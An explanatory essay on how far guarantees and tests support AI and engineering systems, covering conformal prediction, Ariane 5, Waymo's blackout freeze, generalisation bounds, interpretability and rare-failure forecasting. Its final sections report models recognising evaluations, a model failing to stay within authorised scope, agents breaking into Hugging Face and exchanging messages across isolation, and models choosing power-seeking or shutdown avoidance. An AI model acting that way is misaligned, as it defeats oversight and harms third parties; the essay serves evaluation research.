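Suppose a power company has a model that predicts daily demand, and it sets aside 99 days not used to build the model. It calculates the model's error on each of those days, ignoring the sign, and finds the 90th smallest. The interval for a new day is the prediction plus or minus that amount. The guarantee requires the 99 days and the new day to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one unchanging source, but not if demand is rising over time.

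If the days are exchangeable, the new day's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors. The interval contains the true demand exactly when that error is among the smallest 90, which happens with probability 90% (or slightly more if errors can tie). *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives most of conformal prediction from basic facts of this kind. The 90% guarantee holds for any model, although a bad model gives wide intervals.

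Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With plenty of past data, the 90% interval is about ±1.645. If the errors become more spread out and the company keeps the same interval, coverage falls.

| New standard deviation | Share of days inside ±1.645 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 1.25 | 81% |
| 1.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 42% |

The program still labels the interval "90%" in every row.

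Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage such changes can cost. They give each past case *i* a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and prove that

coverage lost ≤ Σ *wᵢdᵢ* / (1 + Σ *wᵢ*)

Here *dᵢ* measures how much the distribution of the whole data set changes if case *i* swaps places with the new case. It is a *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, *dᵢ* = 0 for every case, so the method loses no coverage.

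When the standard deviation doubles, the old and new error distributions differ most in the probability of an error within about ±1.36, which falls from 82.6% to 50.3%. The distance between the distributions is therefore 0.323. For independent data, Barber and colleagues show that *dᵢ* is at most twice this distance, minus the distance squared, which is 0.54. If every past case has weight 1, as in the ordinary method, the bound allows a loss of up to about 54 percentage points, compared with an actual loss of 31.

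Giving recent days more weight can lower the bound. Suppose the change happened 100 days ago and the company has 900 earlier days on record. With equal weights, the bound is about 49 points. If instead each day's weight is 3% lower than the next day's, the 900 old days have a combined weight of about 1.5 out of 32, and the bound falls to 2.5 points. However, the intervals then depend on the equivalent of about 32 days of data, so their width is less stable.

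When Barber and colleagues tested their method on records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed near 90%. But nobody can calculate the bound without knowing how far the new case differs from the old ones. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that using the weights means assuming the recent past is similar enough. The weights barely help when the change is very recent.

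Other methods make different assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee when the inputs change but their relation to the outcome doesn't, if the user knows how much more or less common each input has become. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that adjusts the confidence level after each outcome. For a target of 90%, it raises the level by nine small steps after a miss and lowers it by one after a success. These changes balance only if one interval in ten misses, so the long-run rate is right however the data change. In 2024, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Rina Foygel Barber and Stephen Bates showed that the steps can shrink over time, so that the intervals also settle down if conditions are stable. The last two methods work only if the user finds out whether each interval was right. A power company can do this the next day, but a hospital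 that predicts five-year survival has to wait five years.

### Ariane 5

Engineers also reuse informal arguments outside their scope. An unusually well-documented example, though not one involving AI, caused the first Ariane 5 rocket to break up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board describes the cause in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5 measured its movements with almost the same unit and software as its predecessor, Ariane 4. One function aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a late pause in the countdown would not force a realignment lasting 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its engineers left it in, apparently because they preferred not to change software that worked.

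The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. They protected only four, to limit the computer's workload and because they believed the other three could not get too large. For horizontal velocity, this was true on Ariane 4 because of its path in the first 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

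About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded the limit. The unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The engineers' argument that the number would always fit depended on the rocket flying like Ariane 4. The board found no justification for the decision in the source code. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the problem, and recommended that engineers identify hidden assumptions and state every restriction on a device's use.

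The backup unit had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. If two units each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. That calculation works for the random hardware faults the designers had in mind, but not for software faults when both units run the same software on the same flight.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

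Developers of self-driving cars try to state such restrictions in advance. The *operational design domain* of a driving system is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to work, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. It resembles the scope of a guarantee, but usually no theorem shows that the system will work under those conditions, so a car can still fail inside its domain. The developers may also overlook a relevant condition when they define the domain.

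On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

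According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

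A procedure like this can fail suddenly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is hardly any delay. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a car that asks for confirmation waits 15 minutes. Each intersection still looks like one the car can handle. The unstated condition is that the whole fleet sends no more requests than staff can answer, and a description of one car's surroundings would not include it.

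Two other accounts point to more ways the cars depended on one another and on the city. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks, and raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing in an earthquake, flood or fire.

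Waymo's account gives no figures for how many cars stopped or how long they waited, and it doesn't mention the phone networks. The company has said it will give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some of the caution they provided.

### How far to trust a method outside its scope

Of the four senses of "heuristic", out-of-scope use can mislead people most, because the theorem makes them more confident than this use justifies. People who follow a rule of thumb usually know that only experience supports it, but they often keep using an exact figure from a theorem after the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. For example, a power company might keep enough reserve to cover the top of its 90% interval, expecting demand to exceed it on 5% of days. If the standard deviation of the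 errors doubles, that happens on about 21% of days. Staff who know that the 90% comes from a proof have less reason to check it than if they regarded it as an estimate, and they may never have read the assumptions.

The danger of using a method where its guarantee does not apply depends on how much people rely on the guarantee. Engineers who used Adam mostly relied on their own results, so its false convergence theorem did them little harm. A system can also do harm when no theorem is involved, as when Uber's self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

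The theorem does not show that the method is reliable outside its scope, so other evidence is needed. Sometimes another theorem provides part of it. Barber's bound limits the loss of coverage when conditions change only slightly, much as the factor *w* limits the damage from an inadmissible estimate in A*. Other failures are sudden. Ariane's software worked until the number exceeded 32,767. Before using a method out of scope, an engineer should find out whether it would degrade gradually or fail suddenly.

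Safety also depends on what the system does after an assumption fails. Ariane's unit detected its error at once, but its response led to the loss of the rocket. Stopping and asking for help is a cautious response for a Waymo car, but many cars stopped on one street can delay an ambulance.

Failures of this kind are easier to predict than failures of ad hoc design, because an engineer can ask what would make each of the theorem's assumptions false and who would notice. The assumption that new cases will resemble old ones is the hardest to check in advance. Standard bounds on a neural network's error also depend on it, and people tacitly make it whenever they apply test results to changed conditions. The power company can at least count its misses. With 90% coverage and independent errors, six or more misses in 20 days would happen only about 1% of the time. After the standard deviation doubled,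 the figure would be about 89%.

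## Whether neural networks are heuristic, and in which senses

People often call neural networks heuristic without saying which part they mean. A network is heuristic in the sense of guiding a search only when another program uses its scores to decide what to examine next, as in KataGo. The word can also refer to a training procedure that engineers designed ad hoc, to reliance on a theorem about the network's errors outside the theorem's scope, or to rules of thumb that the trained model may contain although nobody wrote them.

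### The alchemy dispute

In an award speech at the machine-learning conference NIPS in December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he was complaining that the field relied more and more on tricks that work well but are poorly understood. In a *Science* article reproduced by MindBlog (2018), François Chollet, also at Google, gave the example of researchers adopting favourite ways of setting the learning rate, or step size, without knowing why one worked better than another.

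In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Facebook's Yann LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before optical theory and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought that waiting for theory could hold back useful methods, and that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years partly because no theorem guaranteed that training would succeed, although the networks already worked well.

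Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, answered that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. One of his suggestions was the ablation study, in which researchers remove the parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Such studies can show which ad hoc components help, but they can miss interactions like those that OpenAI blamed for the GPT-4o update. Neither Rahimi nor LeCun wanted to stop using methods that lacked a theory, so they disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests.

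### Batch normalisation

Researchers have tested the accepted explanation of batch normalisation, a trick that Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015 to make training faster and more stable. For each unit in a layer, it takes the unit's values over a small batch of training examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The network then rescales and shifts the results by learned amounts.

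Suppose a unit has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four examples. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the earlier layers change and the unit's values become 12, 14, 16 and 18, the normalised values stay the same. Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked because of this stability. Without it, each layer has to keep adapting as the layers before it change, a problem they called internal covariate shift.

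In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps by stabilising the inputs to each layer. They trained an image network with batch normalisation and added random noise after the normalised layers, drawn from a distribution that changed at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the one without. The same amount of noise prevented the unnormalised network from training.

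Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers were updated. Batch normalisation often increased this change, although the original explanation implied that it should fall. They proposed instead that the method makes the loss smoother, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer step. In their measurements, the gradient changed nearly 100 times less along a step with batch normalisation. Other ways of normalising gave similar benefits, even though they made the layers' inputs shift more.

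This debate is over, and most current language models use related methods that normalise each example separately. Theory has also explained part of the benefit. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalised unit doubles its values, their mean and their standard deviation, so the output doesn't change and depends only on the direction of the weights, not their length. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes some of the faster training to this separation of length from direction.

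The separation also means that the effective step size adjusts automatically during training. Since changing the length of the weights doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and each step makes them slightly longer. Suppose a step moves weights of length 1 sideways by 0.1, which turns them by about 5.7 degrees. If the weights had length 10, the gradient would be a tenth as large, so the step would move them by 0.01 and turn them by only 0.057 degrees. Steps that are too large therefore lengthen the weights until the turns become small enough. Sanjeev Arora, Zhiyuan Li and Kaifeng Lyu used this in 2018 to prove that, even if no one tunes the step size for these weights, gradient descent approaches a point where the gradient is zero.

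Classical theory guarantees that gradient descent makes progress only when the curvature of the loss, λ, is below 2/α, where α is the step size. On a bowl-shaped loss, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − αλ, so above that limit training overshoots further each time. Jeremy Cohen and his co-authors found in 2021 that when gradient descent trains a neural network, the curvature typically rises to about 2/α and stays there, while the loss keeps falling over the long run. Training therefore routinely runs outside the classical guarantee. Adam, the usual replacement for plain gradient descent, was also popular long before it had a correct proof of convergence.

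As Rahimi said, the training procedure is partly ad hoc, and LeCun was right that explanations come later. But batch normalisation shows that engineers can use a component successfully for years while believing a wrong explanation of why it works. Anyone who used that explanation to predict which changes were safe would have wrongly expected the added noise to do serious damage.

### What a generalisation bound promises

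A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. The simplest version starts with a list of *M* possible models, fixed before anyone sees the data. For any one of them, the chance that its error rate on *n* independent examples falls short of its true error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). Training might pick any model on the list, so the chance that at least one of them misleads us this badly is at most *M* times as large. Setting that equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

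gap ≤ √((ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever model training picks.

Suppose we have a million examples and set δ at 1%. A fairly small network with a million 32-bit parameters can take 2^32,000,000 forms, so the formula limits the gap to 333 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous* because it is true but useless, since no error rate exceeds 100%.

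More refined classical bounds measure how many different patterns of labels a type of network can fit, rather than counting models. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and his co-authors showed why this did not help with large networks. They took 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, replaced the correct labels with random ones, and trained standard networks on them. The networks learned every random label, but on new pictures they could only guess and were wrong about 90% of the time. A bound that depends only on the type of network and the number of examples must also hold for random labels. Even when the labels are correct, it therefore can't guarantee a gap of less than about 90 points between the error on the training pictures and the error on new ones. Yet with correct labels, the same networks did well on new pictures.

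Later bounds also account for what the network has learned, for example by measuring how far it can be compressed. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten categories has to store about 166,000 bits, while one that has found a regular pattern may need far fewer. If the designers can compress the trained network to 20,000 bits, in a format they chose beforehand, *M* is 2^20,000 and the limit on the gap in the example falls to 8.3 points.

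*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to obtain the first informative bounds for pretrained language models. It covered models of nearly a billion parameters, and the larger models were easier to compress and had better bounds. However, the compression was so severe that the compressed models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) reduced this problem by counting tokens (words or pieces of words) as data points instead of whole documents. There are far more tokens than documents, so *n* is much larger and the compression can be gentler. The resulting bounds cover models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and is used in practice.

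These results are good evidence that language models do more than memorise. But they only certify how well a model predicts the next token in text from the same source as its training data. A model can predict text well and still answer incorrectly, because a lot of text contains mistakes.

Like conformal prediction, these bounds assume that the source of the data does not change. Suppose a model is always right about common cases and always wrong about one rare type that makes up 2% of its training source. Its error rate is 2%, and a bound may correctly guarantee that it is below 10%. If the rare type makes up 30% of the cases in use, the error rate is 30%. Adding a term for the difference between the two sources, as Barber's bound does, helps only if someone knows how large the difference is. Developers who rely on a generalisation bound for a chatbot whose users can ask about anything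 are therefore using the bound outside its guaranteed scope.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Bounds don't show what a model has learned, so some researchers examine its internal computations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. The problems covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers small enough for each model to handle as a single token. For Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the limit was 1,000.

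To find the parts that mattered, the researchers ran the model on one problem, replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers could recognise a pattern in 91% of these units. For example, one unit responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range a more likely output.

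Many such rules together can pick out one answer. Suppose a second unit favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours numbers between 140 and 165. The only number that all three favour is 158, which is the correct answer to 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers then switched off the units for one type of rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 well-chosen units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The rules therefore cause the answers. However, the researchers chose the categories of rule themselves, and they note that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

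In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with simpler ones trained to imitate them, and traced the computation through the replacement. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

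Each path is only a partial rule, but together they can give the exact answer. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number within that distance of the estimate has the right last digit. The rules would therefore be guaranteed to give the correct answer for all sums where the estimate is that close.

The model also uses the table in different contexts. The same part of the model became active when it had to predict when an astronomical observation would end or the year of a journal volume, because both required adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced that part with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. However, the simpler parts used for the tracing only approximate the real model, so the tracing may miss some of what the model does.

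### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also make excellent predictions without learning the law that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, including in systems it had not seen.

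Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should do this well, since the force follows from the masses and the distance, but the predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas was then applied to the model's predictions in five samples of solar systems, and it found a different, meaningless formula for each. In one, the force depended only on a single mass and not on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

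Models trained on the board game Othello gave a clue to what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took a model trained to predict moves and trained it further to reproduce the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept enough information about the board to predict moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that design choices explain much of the result about orbits. Vafa's model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and started with an unrelated random code for each one, so it had to learn which intervals are close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not have calculated gravity. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that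 small errors would not build up.

They also varied how many past positions the network could see. For short time steps, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did. The table shows how well a simple formula could recover each quantity from the networks' internal values. A score of 1 means perfect recovery.

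| Positions the network sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw a hundred positions also made more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone didn't favor Newton's law. This result doesn't overturn Vafa's, because the tests differ. Liu's task was simpler, and being able to read a quantity from a network's internal values doesn't prove that the network uses it. But Liu's result does show that testing one design isn't enough to conclude that transformers don't learn physical laws.

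### Networks that compute a general rule

Some small networks learn a procedure that works for every input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network soon memorised the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called *grokking*.

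Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network did it:

1. It converts each number *a* into an angle, *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn, for a few fixed whole numbers *k*.
2. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* into the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*, added up over the values of *k*.

The cosine is largest when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens for every *k* when *c* is the correct answer. The network the researchers studied used the frequencies *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5, while an answer off by one scores about −2. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95%.

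Other work has found general procedures that earlier researchers had missed. In multiplication modulo a prime, networks had seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had analysed these networks in the wrong terms. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers only requires adding their exponents, and when the network is analysed in terms of exponents, its method looks as simple as the one for addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one abstract procedure behind networks that had seemed to add in different ways.

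These networks are tiny and do only one task, but Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report a similar method in three mid-sized language models. The models place numbers along a helix and add by combining rotations. Nikankin and colleagues also found a bag of heuristics in two of these models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

The two findings may partly describe the same thing. A number's position along a helix gives its approximate size, and its position around the helix gives a remainder, such as its last digit. A unit that responds to one of these would seem to follow a rule about a range or a last digit. Nikankin and colleagues regard such rotations as only part of a more complex mechanism, and the question remains open. For now, the term "bag of heuristics" reflects the limits of researchers' explanations as well as what the model contains.

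### Does a bag of rules fail on new problems?

By 2026, language models could solve many research-level problems in mathematics, including problems that specialists had written so that no solution was available to copy. Either those models contain something better than a collection of partial rules, or such a collection can solve problems unlike those in its training data. The studies of arithmetic can't show which is true, because they used models from 2024 or earlier.

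Nikankin's models had to answer in one step, whereas a model that writes out its work can use the same rules repeatedly. A person who has memorised the sum of every pair of digits, with and without a carried 1, knows 200 facts. By applying these facts column by column, they can add numbers of any length, almost none of which they have seen before. Memorised parts can therefore make up a general procedure. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) give an example of such reuse inside a network. They copied a small, accurate addition network into a larger one, which they then trained mainly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

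Small errors accumulate over many steps. If each column is right 99.9% of the time, a sum with 20 columns is right 98% of the time, but one with 1,000 columns is right only 37% of the time. A model like this would succeed on new problems but fail on long ones, unless something caught its mistakes along the way. Checking can often catch them in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of reliability in medical advice or driving, where a wrong answer may go unnoticed until it does harm.

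Learning a general law doesn't remove the problem of scope either. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces will work far outside its training, unlike one that fits curves. But all their training data came from suns of the same mass. Their Newtonian network receives only two positions, which don't reveal the sun's mass, so if the mass doubled, the network would predict half the true acceleration. A hundred positions would contain evidence of the change, though the network that receives them might not use it.

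Engineers also can't yet use knowledge of the rules inside a model to predict which answers will be wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They found that more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, where they had expected too few, but that together those rules favoured the correct answer slightly less.

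## What testing can show about a system without a guarantee

Developers can't yet predict a language model's mistakes from its internal rules, so they mostly run it many times and count the failures. Even a model that never fails in testing could still fail in ways too rare to have turned up, and a short calculation shows how often that could happen.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and a developer tries it on *n* cases drawn independently from the same source. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, we set this probability at 5%:

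(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So −*np* ≈ −3, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the rate above which it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The probability that the true rate is below this limit also depends on how plausible the different rates were before testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

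| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Daily failures at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 |

The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* if one test fails and 6.3/*n* if two fail. Developers usually respond to a failure by changing the system. The earlier tests were then strictly tests of a different system, so the count should restart at zero.

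Starting again with a new version and fresh tests can also mislead. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, each of which fails on 1 case in 10,000, and gives each one 30,000 fresh tests. Any one version has a 5% chance of passing every test, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does is 64%. A developer who releases that version and reports only its tests will claim more than the evidence supports.

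### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation regulators want an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the 3/*n* rule would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish the reliability of software in such systems.

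They also considered whether using several programs could reduce the testing needed. If three teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, provided that they fail independently. Testing each program takes a few thousand hours. But the programs may share a weakness, as Ariane's two identical units did, and nobody can show that joint failures are that rare without observing about a billion hours of operation.

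Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how long a system will keep working after *t* hours without a failure. Suppose we start out treating all failure rates as equally plausible. The clean record then gives each rate λ a weight of e^(−λ*t*), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted *t* hours. Averaging over the rates with these weights, we get

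probability of surviving another *s* hours = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. Someone who was more confident before the test will get higher figures, but most of the extra confidence comes from that earlier belief, which needs other evidence to support it.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or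 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no worse.

By this standard, Cruise's five million miles were too few to show much about the death rate. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on that rate would have been 60 per 100 million miles, 55 times the human rate.

### Tests have to resemble real use

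Much like conformal prediction, all these figures rely on the assumption that the test cases are drawn in the same way as the cases the system will handle.

If the mix of cases changes, a weaker limit can still hold. Suppose no kind of case is more than *k* times as common in use as it was in the tests. Each kind then contributes at most *k* times as much to the failure rate, so the rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in testing. For example, suppose a driverless car crosses 30,000 junctions in tests without a failure, and traffic signals are dark at 1 junction in 10,000. During a power cut, they might be dark at 1 in 10. Here *k* is 1,000, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The limit has to be this high because the tests probably included only about three dark signals. If they had included none, *k* would be infinite and the tests would set no limit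 on the failure rate in use.

Failures that are rare in ordinary use can become common when an adversary looks for them. Wang and colleagues' attacker, for instance, found a weakness in KataGo that years of ordinary play had not exposed. Someone who knows how to cause a failure can cause it in every game, even if it turns up in only one ordinary game in a billion.

A different problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Even if the questions are typical of real use, something else may give the test away, and the model may then behave better than it otherwise would. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. In 2025 Joe Needham and his co-authors gave language models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that if we pick one transcript of each type at random,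 the model has an 83% chance of giving the test the higher rating. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will act differently in it, but developers can no longer assume that it won't. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

### Two tests from 2026

A failed test depends much less on these assumptions than a passed one. Even if the test wasn't typical, it proves that the system can fail in that way, but not how often it will in use. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI didn't need to know the exact failure rate to make that decision.

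The 3/*n* calculation also leaves out the harm that testing can do. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (language models that can act through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A developer who runs 30,000 tests to look for a failure that happens once in 10,000 should expect to cause it about three times, so the test environment has to be able to contain it.

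The 1,200 agents were not independent tests. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If one agent's behaviour can spread to the rest, the whole group may count as a single trial. One trial without a failure puts an upper limit of only 95% on the failure rate, which is almost no information.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

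A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmful answer an average of once in 1,000 tries. A single test of that question will almost certainly pass, but if 3,000 people ask it, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use small probabilities of harmful answers to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, then use the ten highest values to work out how quickly the highest probability grows as the number of questions increases.

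The forecast relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. If we write the worst probability as 10^(−*k*), then for one common type of distribution *k* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so *k* = 4, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so *k* = 3. The factor is then 3/4, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 questions is *k* = 2.25, a probability of about 1 in 180.

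| Number of questions | *k* | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate as many as 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their method, which relied on the ten worst results, forecast too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than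 it is.

The advantage was larger when Jones and colleagues forecast how common very bad requests would be, those with a chance of success above a level that almost none of the test requests had reached. The method's forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. They also told a model to play different roles, such as a health assistant, and forecast how often it would choose to seek power or avoid a shutdown in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were also fairly accurate, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does elsewhere.

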